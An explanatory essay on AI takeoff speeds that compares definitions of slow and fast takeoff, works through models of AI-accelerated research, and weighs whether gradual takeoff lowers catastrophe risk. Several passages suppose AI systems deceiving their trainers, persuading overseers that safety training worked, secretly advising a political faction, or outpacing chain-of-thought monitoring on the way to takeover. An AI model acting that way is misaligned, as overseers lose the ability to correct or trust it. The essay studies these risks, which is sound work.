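# Slow AI takeoff: does it make catastrophe more or less likely, and could it bring superintelligence sooner?

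## What "slow takeoff" means

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence of roughly human ability to superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Researchers usually define its starting point as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. They have disagreed since at least 2008 about how takeoff would happen. In a fast takeoff, AI has modest effects on the world until it crosses some threshold, and then its ability jumps. In a slow takeoff, AI improves through many systems, each somewhat better than the last, and the later ones change the world a great deal before superintelligence exists.

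Both slow and fast takeoff normally include recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. When each gain in ability arrives faster than the one before, the result is an intelligence explosion. A slow takeoff can therefore still lead to very powerful AI, and many who expect one think it would be over within a few years, not decades. Some argue that it would bring superintelligence sooner than a fast takeoff. People who expect a slow takeoff also disagree about doom, shorthand for AI causing human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. These arguments are hard to follow partly because writers have used "slow" to mean several different things.

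### Date, duration and shape

A takeoff can be called slow because it starts late, takes a long time, or happens without abrupt jumps. A "timeline" is the calendar date by which someone expects a given level of AI. Duration is the time from AGI to superintelligence. Shape is whether ability rises in small steps or in leaps. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, distinguished date from speed in a two-by-two grid, with short or long timelines on one axis and slow or fast takeoff on the other. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) quotes that grid and treats continuity as a further dimension.

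A timetable with made-up dates shows how freely the three can vary.

| AGI | Superintelligence | Duration | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2032 | 1 year | Abrupt: little change until the final month |
| 2027 | 2032 | 5 years | Smooth: a slightly better system every month |
| 2059 | 2060 | 1 year | Smooth: a slightly better system every week |
| 2050 | 2060 | 10 years | Abrupt: nine flat years, then a leap |

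The 2031 takeoff is the only one that can't be called "slow" in any sense. The dates also don't determine whether progress is gradual or sudden. Progress from AGI in 2027 to superintelligence in 2032 could come through sixty small monthly gains, or through four flat years followed by a leap. Both patterns are possible in every row, which makes eight combinations in all.

A reader's reply to Raymond Arnold's *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024) gives a plausible route to the smooth, one-year takeoff in 2059. Suppose that training ever larger models leads to superintelligence with no special breakthrough, but that the final training run needs about 10^34 arithmetic operations, and the first AI to transform the economy needs 3 × 10^33, nearly a third as many. The world would then wait a long time for enough computing power to train the AI that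 transforms the economy, and perhaps one more year for enough to train superintelligence.

These possibilities may not be equally likely. If AI has to improve its chips and power supply as well as its software, the transition will probably take longer and show signs in the economy earlier, a point also made in the discussion under Arnold's post.

### From Hanson and Yudkowsky to Bostrom

The argument took shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander (2022) recalls following the debate. Hanson compared AI to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which people improved one technology after another over decades or centuries, and no one can identify a single day when the world changed. Yudkowsky expected the transition to take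 between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

The label "slow" fits Hanson's view badly, though it was a natural choice. According to Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), a catalogue of the competing definitions, Hanson thought machine intelligence could make the world economy double on a timescale of months. He rejected the idea that one project, or a handful, would outstrip everyone else. In Yudkowsky's scenario, nicknamed "foom", a single system improved itself until the rest of the world could no longer control it. Their original disagreement was at least as much about how concentrated the gains would be as about how quickly they would come.

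The philosopher Nick Bostrom set that vocabulary aside in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* and used a clock. Bostrom counted the time from a roughly human-level system to one vastly more intelligent than all of present humanity put together. A takeoff lasting decades or centuries is slow, one lasting months or years is moderate, and one lasting minutes to days is fast. Behind the clock stood a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to the book, gives as:

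Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If human researchers supply a constant effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence rises linearly. If the system instead does most of the work itself, with effort proportional to its own intelligence, growth becomes exponential, and equal gains in ability take less and less time. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear again. How long a takeoff lasts therefore depends heavily on how quickly the remaining problems get harder, which nobody knew in 2014.

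Some of Bostrom's readers objected that calendar time matters less than the amount of work needed to make AI safe. Others doubted that takeoff has clear endpoints. AI is likely to surpass people in some fields long before others, so there may be no identifiable day when it becomes "human-level" and takeoff begins.

### Christiano's output test

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that doesn't require such a day. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. By Alexander's figure, world output currently doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The definition tests whether the world goes through a period of very fast growth before growth becomes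 faster still.

Suppose world output is 100 at the start of 2030. If it reaches 200 by the start of 2034 and 400 a year later, the takeoff was slow. If it grows 3% a year to about 113 by the start of 2034 and then doubles to 225 during that year, the takeoff was fast. The word "complete" means that the four years must end before the single year begins. Otherwise every takeoff with a one-year doubling would count as slow, because any four-year stretch of growth containing that year also includes a doubling.

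Christiano argued that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still have an enormous effect. AI that can push economic growth to about 50% a year should therefore come before AI that pushes it to 100%, with a gap of years rather than months or decades. Bostrom's definitions class a transition of a few years as moderate, so two people could agree on every date and still disagree about whether the takeoff is slow.

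*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports a search of estimates of past world output for fast takeoffs by this standard, meaning any doubling over n years that came without an earlier doubling over 4n years. There appear to be two. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, with no record of a doubling in the 24,000 years before. It doubled again in the thousand years after 4000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as four thousand. The Industrial Revolution is not one of the two, so it was a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. This is only weak support for expecting another slow takeoff, because the two exceptions fall where the records are sparsest, and one of them coincides with agriculture, one of the few changes in history as large as the one AI might bring.

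### The objection to measuring by output

Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on that search for precedents, came to think that output was the wrong thing to watch. Kokotajlo was concerned with the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different capabilities and with different delays, so growth would not necessarily come first.

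The economic speedup could come second in several ways. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design products, build factories and get past regulators, and AI has to become cheaper than the workers it replaces. Taking political power may require much less. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be useless to most businesses but still secretly plan strategy for a political faction. An AI hostile to human interests might at first only need to persuade the people in charge that its safety training had worked and that those asking for more safeguards were paranoid. Or rival superpowers could hoard their best systems, which would then barely affect growth figures.

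The test can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Kokotajlo imagined a government commandeering a country's computing centres and building a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents, and the point of no return passes. Because the AI is so expensive to run, the economy then accelerates gradually enough to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Christiano's test would class this takeoff as slow, although nobody had the years of useful warning that "slow" suggests.

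Kokotajlo cited European conquest as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be following its old trend. A reply cited estimates that Britain's population grew about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast for the period, and about 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Growth was therefore already speeding up, at least in the countries doing the conquering, and Kokotajlo conceded that the case gave less support than he had thought. The argument about differing delays does not depend on this example.

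Kokotajlo preferred to define a slow takeoff by what people hope it will bring before the point of no return. These hopes include warning shots (harmful or alarming AI incidents, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act), widespread concern about the risk, a variety of AI systems rather than copies of one, and several competing projects. He also included a general sense that the world had become strange. This definition is much harder to measure than one based on output, but it has the advantage of naming what matters.

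### The exchange of 2021

Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion about output from a very different forecast. In an online exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he objected that Christiano's essay described the fast view in terms its holders would not use. The essay said that on the fast view, growth would jump from 3% to 3,000% a year without passing through 30%. Yudkowsky instead expected growth to stay near 5% until everyone died. He argued that regulation and slow adoption keep world output on its course, and that only an AI powerful enough to get around them would change that course. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval and manufacture take up nearly all the time.

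Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether an AI slightly worse than another would have nearly as much impact. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the chimpanzee, which has most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies will select AI for usefulness at every step. Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison should not carry much weight. He also noted that Christiano, though he argued for slow takeoff, gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

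Part of the disagreement was over whether to measure an AI's ability or its effects on society. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The AI's ability grows at a constant rate, yet anyone watching its effects would call the change sudden.

### Cotra's yardstick

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, looks for those effects in physical technology. Take the average pace at which people have improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft, industrial chemistry and computer hardware over the last 20 years or so. Then suppose that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, will the fields make in each calendar year? An answer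 of ten would mean that a single year brings what people alone would have needed a decade to do. (The corresponding figure for AI research itself, how many times faster AI progress runs than it would without help from AI, is the pace multiplier.)

Cotra describes three futures, all of which assume that scientific thinking is fully automated in mid-2028. In the fast one, AI spends months improving its own software until it is unimaginably superhuman, while physical technology barely changes. Centuries' worth of inventions then arrive within months, weeks or even days. In the slow one, AI also helps to improve AI, but this feedback loop needs robots and factories that can build the chips and machines AI runs on. Physical progress speeds up before science is fully automated, and the world becomes unrecognisable over a matter of years. In the third, there is no takeoff, and AI makes research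 modestly faster or merely stops it from slowing down.

The number is useful for judging strategic advantage. A country with a six-month lead in AI can probably impose its will on others if those six months are equivalent to centuries of weapons development, but probably cannot if they are equivalent to one year. The number also avoids some of the ambiguity of "AGI". Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a weaker kind of AI, which makes their predicted takeoff look longer than it would under a stricter definition.

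Still, part of Kokotajlo's objection applies to this yardstick too. In Cotra's fast future, physical technology barely changes during the decisive months, so someone waiting for better batteries and spacecraft could miss the takeoff. Cotra acknowledges that AI ability would climb quickly but smoothly over the same period, and uses the graph of physical technology to convey how the takeoff would feel to people outside the AI companies.

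### Slow, smooth or gradual

For a long time Arnold thought "slow takeoff" meant one that took more calendar time, and only later learned that its proponents meant a smooth one, which might well be faster. Arnold predicts that policymakers new to the subject will make the same mistake and plan as though they had more time than they do. Arnold offered to bet on this but presented no evidence from actual policymakers. Still, the prediction is easy to believe, because the term misled even a regular participant in the debate.

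A replacement is harder to agree on. Arnold suggested "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and opened a poll that also included "gradual" and "abrupt". One reader replied that the gentle-sounding words all still imply ordinary people will have time to notice what is happening and respond. Another thought any pair of labels was too crude, because "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. That reader preferred to name a start point and an end point and give the time between them, which is the best practice where the numbers exist.

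From here on, a takeoff is *gradual* if AI nearly as capable as superintelligence has large effects before superintelligence exists. It is *sudden* if AI has modest effects until it crosses some threshold and its ability jumps. "Gradual" does not imply any particular number of years, and "timeline" refers only to dates.

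## The case that gradual self-improvement brings superintelligence sooner

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that "slower takeoff means faster progress". If weaker systems are already very useful in the years before superintelligence, AI changes the world earlier than it would in a sudden takeoff. Christiano thought the real disagreement was about those years, not about what would happen once superintelligence existed.

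That claim is about AI's impact, and it doesn't strictly follow that superintelligence itself comes earlier. *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, a 2022 post on the LessWrong forum that credits the point partly to Christiano, takes that further step. The post doesn't define "difficulty" exactly, but its argument treats it as an amount of research progress. If two worlds need the same amount to reach AGI, and AI helps with the research in only one of them, that world reaches it first. The post is about reaching AGI, or whatever level of ability sets off explosive growth, but the reasoning applies equally well to superintelligence.

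Arnold, who objected to the word "slow", also weakly expects gradual self-improvement to bring superintelligence sooner, because in a sharp takeoff people tend not to apply AI seriously to AI development until near the end.

### How useful AI could hasten better AI

The most direct way for AI to speed up its own development is to do some of the research. Suppose AI does 20% of the work in almost no time, and people move to the other 80%. A project that used to take ten months then takes eight, so research runs 1.25 times as fast. At 40% the figure is about 1.7, at 90% it is 10, and at 99% it is 100. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, roughly guessed a speed-up of about 1.3 times once AI has automated 20% of the thinking tasks in AI research and about 1.8 times at 40%, close to the figures above for those shares. By this arithmetic, most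 of the speed-up comes when AI takes over the last tasks that people still do.

Growing autonomy matters because it would let a company run more research projects without hiring more researchers. An AI assistant that drafts code saves a researcher time, but the researcher still has to choose the question, design the experiment and interpret the results, so the number of projects depends on the number of researchers. A system that can run a whole project is in effect another researcher, and a company can run as many copies as its computers allow.

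A company that trains an AGI could run a very large number of copies, because training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, quotes a sample calculation in which a company trains an AGI with 10^32 arithmetic operations over four months, and one copy needs 10^16 operations a second to work at human pace. Four months is about 10^7 seconds, so the company's computers perform about 10^25 operations a second. A tenth of that capacity would run 100 million copies. The calculation assumes that about 20,000 good human researchers work on AI software today.

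Assistance speeds up progress much less than this, even when it looks impressive. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI*, estimated that making a company's research engineers twice as productive would speed up overall AI progress only about 1.2 times. Making them four times as productive would speed it up about 1.5 times. Greenblatt thought both estimates were somewhat generous. Engineering is only part of the labour in AI research, and research also depends on computing power for experiments. Greenblatt also estimated that research on algorithms and software accounts for only about 55% of AI progress. Much of the rest comes from using more computing power for training.

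Useful AI also attracts investment. Davidson estimated in 2023 that AI able to do 20% of the world's thinking work could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. People were then spending roughly $20 billion a year on AI software research and $100 billion on hardware research, so investors could justify spending many times more if they came to expect gains on that scale. More money pays for staff, experiments and larger training runs, which lead to more useful AI and further investment.

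Progress doesn't rise in proportion to spending, though. Davidson notes that new recruits may take years to contribute at the frontier, especially in hardware, and that chip production is hard to expand quickly. Doubling the number of researchers also less than doubles the pace of progress, because some duplicate each other's work and some tasks have to wait for others to finish.

Finally, as AI takes over other jobs, more people become available to work on AI as researchers, engineers, overseers or producers of training data. This is probably the weakest of the mechanisms. A displaced translator may be able to check a model's translations within a week, but would probably need more than a year to start designing training methods.

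One commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that the economic mechanisms would have time to work. If research moves very fast, a company may not bother turning its current model into products, because it expects a much better one soon. Investment and job losses would then lag behind AI's abilities. Davidson also thinks leading companies might use their best systems for AI research before selling them widely. The argument would then depend mostly on AI's own contribution to research, which needs no change in the wider economy.

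### A worked example

Suppose superintelligence requires 10 units of research, and human researchers working alone complete 1 unit a year. On the sudden path, AI adds nothing beforehand, so superintelligence takes 10 years.

On the gradual path, each unit of research also produces better AI, which speeds up the rest. After x units, research runs at 1 + 0.2x units a year. The 1 is the human contribution and the 0.2x is AI's. The time needed to complete x units is then

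t = ∫₀ˣ du / (1 + 0.2u) = 5 ln(1 + 0.2x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Ten units take 5 ln 3, or about 5.5 years.

| Research completed | Year on the sudden path | Year on the gradual path | Research speed on the gradual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 0 | 0 | 1.0 a year |
| 2.5 units | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 a year |
| 5 units | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 a year |
| 7.5 units | 7.5 | 4.6 | 2.5 a year |
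| 10 units | 10.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 a year |

*For every choice of AGI difficulty* shows why this must happen with a graph of research speed against time, where the area under the line is the total research done. Both paths need an area of 10. On the sudden path, research speed stays at 1 unit a year, so this takes 10 years. On the gradual path, it rises from 1 to 3 units a year, so the line encloses the same area in about 5.5 years. Human researchers still contribute 1 unit a year, or about 5.5 units in total, and AI contributes the other 4.5.

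The gradual path also leaves less time near the end. Its first half takes 3.5 years and its second half takes 2.0, whereas the second half of the sudden path takes 5. The final unit of research takes about four months on the gradual path, compared with a year on the sudden one. People who need a fixed number of years after the halfway point to pass a law or finish a safety project before superintelligence are therefore worse off on the gradual path.

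Someone who needs visible signs of progress is better off on the gradual path, where AI is speeding up research by half in year 2, about three and a half years before superintelligence. On the sudden path, AI isn't speeding up research at all in year 9. The answer to "How long do we have?" therefore depends on whether we count from the halfway point in the research or from AI's first large effects.

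Davidson's model instead starts takeoff at a level of ability, when AI could readily do 20% of the world's thinking tasks, whether or not anyone has yet put it to work on them. Takeoff ends when AI could do all of them. With the difficulty of AGI held constant, a takeoff that is two years shorter ends about three years later. The 20% system must then arrive about five years later, and the sudden path finishes late because researchers go without its help for those five years.

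The size of the effect depends heavily on the number 0.2, which is made up. If AI helped half as much, at 0.1x, the gradual path would take 6.9 years, and at 0.05x it would take 8.1. Under other assumptions, research speeds up much more sharply. In the example, its speed doubles about every three and a half years. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano imagined AI that doubles the speed of the whole field, then doubles it again in six months, then again in three. If the first doubling takes a year and each one after that takes half as long as the last (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on), the total stays under two years however many doublings there are.

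Greenblatt's 2025 forecast used an equation of the same kind, with guesses about real AI in place of invented units. Let Y be the progress made so far, in years of work at the 2025 pace, and t the calendar time in years. Then

dY/dt = 1 + 0.05 × (2.6 / 0.05)^(Y/5)

This starts at 1.05, a 5% speed-up, and reaches 3.6 after five years' worth of progress. Greenblatt assumed that this much progress would produce a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best human engineers at AI research engineering. With the feedback included, the superhuman coder arrives after about 3.5 calendar years instead of 5. But overall progress doesn't reach twice the 2025 pace until about year 3, so most of the acceleration comes in the last few months.

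### Different theories imply different distances

Yudkowsky called Christiano's framing disingenuous. Saying that AI has its impact "sooner" on the gradual view means measuring from the moment when superintelligence becomes reachable, but Yudkowsky objected that the date of that moment depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales. On a single calendar, he would draw the gradual line starting to rise a little before the sudden line peaks, and peaking later.

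The objection is strong against anyone who infers when takeoff will happen from how sudden it will be. People who expect a sudden takeoff often do so because they think a modest addition to existing designs could be enough, and such an addition could come soon. Others expect a gradual one, often because they think each improvement is hard to get. The LessWrong post accepts that takeoff would be both sudden and early if explosive growth requires only a low level of ability, which AI could reach before companies have found much use for it. It also accepts that takeoff would be both gradual and late if every improvement is hard.

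Suppose, in the worked example, that the person who expects a sudden takeoff thinks superintelligence requires 5 units of research, with no help from AI along the way. It would then arrive in year 5. If the person who expects a gradual takeoff thinks it requires 20 units, with AI helping as before, it would arrive after 5 ln 5, or about 8.0 years. AI's help would save 12 years, but superintelligence would still arrive about 3 years later than on the sudden path.

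In Davidson's model, the easier AGI is to develop, the faster takeoff tends to be, because there is less room for a wide gap between AI that can do 20% of thinking tasks and AI that can do them all. With a median guess that training AGI using 2020 methods would take 10^36 operations, Davidson put about a 25% chance on a takeoff of under a year. Lowering that guess to about 10^31 raised the chance to about 40%. Early AGI therefore goes with a fast takeoff when comparing different levels of difficulty, but with a slow takeoff at any one level.

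Most arguments between forecasters are about how hard superintelligence is to build. Cotra described fast and slow futures that both reach fully automated science in 2028, but warned in a footnote that the shared date was artificial, since anyone who expects a slower takeoff probably also expects that milestone later. Gradualists whose forecasts already account for AI speeding up research shouldn't move them earlier just because they hear that "gradual means sooner".

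An early arrival could also make a gradual takeoff likelier, rather than result from one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the argument, which is that a compute overhang would have had less time to build up. A compute overhang is a stock of unused computing power that would let AI ability jump once someone found a method to use it. Early dates and gradual takeoffs would then go together even if AI contributed nothing to research, so finding them together wouldn't prove that AI's help was the cause.

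### What to hold constant

The LessWrong post was originally titled "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines", and its opening made this claim with the qualifier "all else being equal". A commenter called the title very misleading and asked whether "all else" meant the total research effort, the human research effort, or the rule by which people decide where to put their resources. The author agreed and changed the wording to "for every choice of AGI difficulty".

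The commenter's question matters a lot because the argument works only if AI's work adds to human work. If human effort stays at 1 unit a year, AI's help cuts the wait from 10 years to 5.5. If total effort stays at 1 unit a year, AI only replaces work that people would have done, and both paths take 10 years. It is reasonable to assume that AI's work would add to human work at companies competing to build better AI, but the assumption would fail if they used AI mainly to cut their research staff.

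Another commenter thought that holding the difficulty fixed was still not enough, and gave an example in which the result reverses. The example assumes that a system half as difficult as AGI arrives in the same year on both paths, rather than assuming the same year for AGI itself and then adding AI's help. The halfway system leads straight to AGI on the sudden path, while the second half of the work remains on the gradual path. AI's help then brings the gradual date forward, but perhaps not enough to beat the sudden path.

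In the worked example, human researchers reach the halfway system in year 5. If that system jumps straight to superintelligence, the sudden path gets there in year 5.0, ahead of the gradual path's 5.5. If the gradual path also reaches its halfway system in year 5, it still needs another 2.0 years, so it arrives in year 7.0.

The commenter's figures are slightly odd. Suppose the shared halfway date is year 10. Without help from AI, the gradual path would reach AGI in year 15. In the commenter's example, AI's help brings the halfway system forward to year 5 and AGI to year 12.5. The second half of the work would then take 7.5 years with AI's help, compared with 5 years without it. If it still took 5 years, both paths would reach AGI in year 10, and if AI shortened it at all, the gradual path would get there first.

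So the reversal depends on how much AI helps. In the worked example, the sudden path reaches superintelligence first only if its jump comes after fewer than about 5.5 units of research. If AI helped twice as much, at 0.4x, the gradual path would take 4.0 years and get there before a jump in year 5.

In a footnote, Alexander addresses a closely related problem with his claim that a slow takeoff is in one sense necessarily faster than a fast one. He based the claim on his graphs, where the slow line is higher at every point, and he asks whether that is just a result of where he drew the sudden jump. He answers that if there is such a jump somewhere along the path, researchers will reach it sooner with AI's help than without it. This compares two worlds with the same jump in the same place. The two comparisons can be combined.

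| | Superintelligence takes all 10 units | The halfway system jumps straight to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds nothing beforehand | 10.0 years | 5.0 years |
| AI speeds up research along the way | 5.5 years | 3.5 years |

AI's help with research and a jump in AI progress each bring the date forward, with or without the other. The usual contrast between gradual and sudden takeoff changes both at once, comparing 5.5 years with help and no jump to 5.0 years with a jump and no help. Which of those is earlier depends entirely on the numbers used. The earliest date, 3.5 years, comes when AI doubles the speed of research and then makes a jump, a case that fits neither "gradual" nor "sudden" very well.

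### AGI tomorrow

Stefan Schubert put the problem more simply in the comments. If AGI arrived tomorrow through a sudden takeoff, he argued, no gradual takeoff could have produced it that early, so at that level of difficulty a gradual takeoff would not bring AGI sooner. Another commenter, Rohin, replied that Schubert had compared two different levels of difficulty. In the sudden case people already know enough to build AGI, and in the gradual case they don't, which is part of why the takeoff would be gradual.

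The reply is fair, but it reveals a weakness in the original claim: if the difficulty of AGI includes everything researchers still have to learn, that difficulty may also determine the shape of takeoff. Schubert also asked about the post's remark that people who think improvements are hard expect takeoff to be both gradual and late. The author answered that if improvements are hard, a sudden takeoff cannot happen, so the gradual one still comes "sooner than never". The author also conceded having used "long timelines" to mean both dates that most people would call late and dates later than on the alternative path.

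"Sooner than never" is a poor defence because the same rule would also justify Schubert's example. If a takeoff that can't happen counts as arriving never, a sudden AGI tomorrow is also sooner than an impossible gradual one. If impossible takeoffs don't count, neither case is evidence about which kind comes sooner. A commenter suggested roughly this second reading of Schubert's example, in which there is no very early gradual takeoff to compare with the sudden one.

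A fair test compares a gradual path and a sudden one that are both possible at the same technical difficulty. Christiano describes such a case in his exchange with Yudkowsky. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day become willing. The technical problem is equally hard whether people start using AI for this research early or late.

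In the example, suppose people keep AI out of research until the halfway point, in year 5. Research speed then doubles immediately from 1 to 2 units a year, and the second half takes 2.0 years, so superintelligence arrives in year 7.0 instead of 5.5. If they wait until they have completed 8 units, the speed jumps from 1 to 2.6 and superintelligence arrives in year 8.7. A longer delay makes the change more sudden and the arrival later. This comparison is the clearest support for the "sooner" argument, because the cases differ only in when AI starts to help.

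### When extra help makes no difference

Another commenter observed that even with the difficulty constant, a gradual takeoff won't bring superintelligence sooner if the sudden path already has all the resources researchers can use. In the example, 1 + 0.2x becomes 1, which puts the gradual path back at 10 years.

Complete saturation of this kind is an extreme case. A limit on how much help researchers can use reduces the effect without removing it. If a shortage of computing power keeps research from ever running at more than twice the human speed, the gradual path takes 3.5 years to complete the first 5 units and 2.5 years to complete the rest. It finishes in year 6.0, only half a year later than with no limit. A lower speed cap would cause a longer delay.

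People disagree about how low the ceiling is. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, holds that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If experiments take 60% of the time on a project and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project still runs only 1.7 times as fast. One reply, in the discussion around *AI 2027 is a bet against Amdahl's law*, is that shortages of computing power could matter a great deal, but only if researchers have no way round them. According to the same reply, much better research taste (skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results), together with flawless execution, might make the same computing power more than 100 times as useful. That figure is one person's impression, but better judgement could mean that researchers need fewer experiments, so the limit doesn't depend only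 on the number of chips.

Yudkowsky raised a more ordinary bottleneck, asking Christiano whether AI has sped up research if it speeds up every part except the journal editors. Christiano replied that he meant the improvement in overall output, including whatever delays occur in practice. Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if a human gatekeeper came to account for most of those delays. Christiano said that his prediction would then be wrong.

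### Would weaker systems help at all?

There is also a disagreement about the technology, which can't be settled by choosing what to hold constant. The "sooner" argument depends on a long period in which AI is useful to AI research but not yet superintelligent. Yudkowsky doubts that such a period has to exist. He compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom sets off others. The reaction dies out if each atom sets off 0.999 more on average, but grows without limit if each sets off 1.001. If self-improving AI has a similar threshold, the last system below it might come only a month, or even an hour, before the one that crosses it. In the example, AI's contribution would then stay near zero until the last few weeks, leaving almost no gradual path.

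Christiano argues that a slower version of any runaway process should have come first. If a system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then years earlier there was probably one that could have done it in a month, and that system would have taken off first. He also argues that if human researchers could double AI's ability in roughly a year, AI would overtake them once it could double its own ability in about a year, long before it could do so in ten seconds.

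This answer is persuasive if self-improvement comes in degrees, and it gives a reason to expect both an early start and a gradual rise. It is much less persuasive if self-improvement can't run at all without some missing part. The reactor comparison shows that such thresholds exist in physics, but not that AI research has one. People were already improving AI without AI's help, so even a weak contribution from AI adds to that progress. This supports Christiano's view of the early stages, though a threshold could still come later, as in the bottom right of the table above.

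### The claim that survives

One commenter proposed replacing the LessWrong post's thesis with "For any choice of AI difficulty, faster pre-takeoff growth rates imply shorter timelines," which the commenter called literally and obviously true. This version also drops the idea that smoothness matters in itself, since fast linear growth can reach a given level before accelerating growth that starts very slowly. Another participant agreed, and thought the original had sounded deeper than it was because it could be read as either a trivial claim or an interesting one that may be false.

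If two paths to superintelligence need the same amount of research, and people contribute the same amount each year on both, then superintelligence arrives earlier on the path where AI adds more usable research at every stage before the end. That path also spends less calendar time on any given stretch of the remaining work. This doesn't establish whether someone who expects a gradual takeoff should predict an earlier date than someone who expects a sudden one, because they usually disagree about how much research is needed.

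The claim is close to a truism, but it has a practical use. In year 2 of the gradual path, research is running at 1.5 units a year and 7.5 units remain. A forecaster who measured that speed correctly and assumed it would stay constant would expect superintelligence in another 5 years, but it would arrive in about 3.5.

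## The case that a slow takeoff lowers the risk

A gradual takeoff may leave people fewer years before superintelligence, but many researchers think it would make those years much more useful. People could study AI systems similar to the dangerous ones and correct their mistakes while they were still in charge. In a sudden takeoff, they would have to prepare for a system unlike any they had seen and get it right the first time.

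### What developers gain from small steps

The central technical problem is alignment, which means getting an AI to act as people intend, including in situations its training didn't cover. Much of this work is hard to do in advance. For example, reasoning models write out a chain of steps before they answer, and developers can read those steps for signs of misbehaviour. Nobody could have tried this before such models existed. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) cites the technique as safety progress that came from progress in AI itself. He also reports that it is becoming less reliable as models improve, so researchers have to keep testing it on the newest ones.

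Small steps also make tests more informative. If engineers have tested one system thoroughly and the next is only slightly more capable, most of what they learned should carry over. But many small steps can still add up to a large risk. Twenty steps that each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe are together as risky as a single leap with an 18% chance. The benefit comes from what engineers learn between steps. If each test let them make the next step a tenth less risky than the last, the total would fall to about 8%.

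Some of that learning would come from failures. Suppose an AI tends to deceive the people who train it. On a gradual path, the first such systems would probably be clumsy at deception, or too weak to do much harm when it worked, and their developers could retrain them or switch them off. On a sudden path, the first system to deceive anyone might already be impossible to stop. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues for releasing weaker versions first, partly so that there are fewer "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

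Weaker AI could also do some of the safety research. Each generation of models would help people align the next, as GPT-5 might help with GPT-6. This works only if the gap between generations stays small, checking alignment research is much easier than doing it, and AI becomes useful for the work before it becomes dangerous. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, offers some early evidence. AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws they would have missed, and OpenAI used the o1 model's reasoning ability to improve its alignment. OpenAI conceded that nobody had yet proved the approach would work for superintelligence.

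In the earlier worked example, superintelligence takes 10 years on the sudden path and about 5.5 on the gradual one. Suppose that safety researchers complete a fifth of a unit of research each year without AI's help, and that AI speeds them up exactly as much as it speeds up everyone else. They then complete 2 units before superintelligence arrives on either path, and the research is probably better on the gradual path because they can do it on more relevant systems. If AI doesn't speed up safety research, they complete only 1.1 units on the gradual path. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that safety progress needed to rise relative to progress in ability, which in this example would require AI to speed up safety researchers more than everyone else.

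### Governments and rival projects

Laws take time to draft, pass and enforce, and legislators usually respond to things that have already happened. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition would let people experience AI's benefits and harms, adapt the economy, put regulation in place, and work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". Outsiders would also have a better chance to notice that a project was becoming dangerous and step in.

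The political benefits depend on calendar time much more than the engineering benefits do. If takeoff consisted of a thousand small improvements over six months, engineers would have many chances to test, but a parliament might have time for only one vote. The argument for gradual takeoff is therefore stronger on technical safety than on politics, unless the takeoff is also long.

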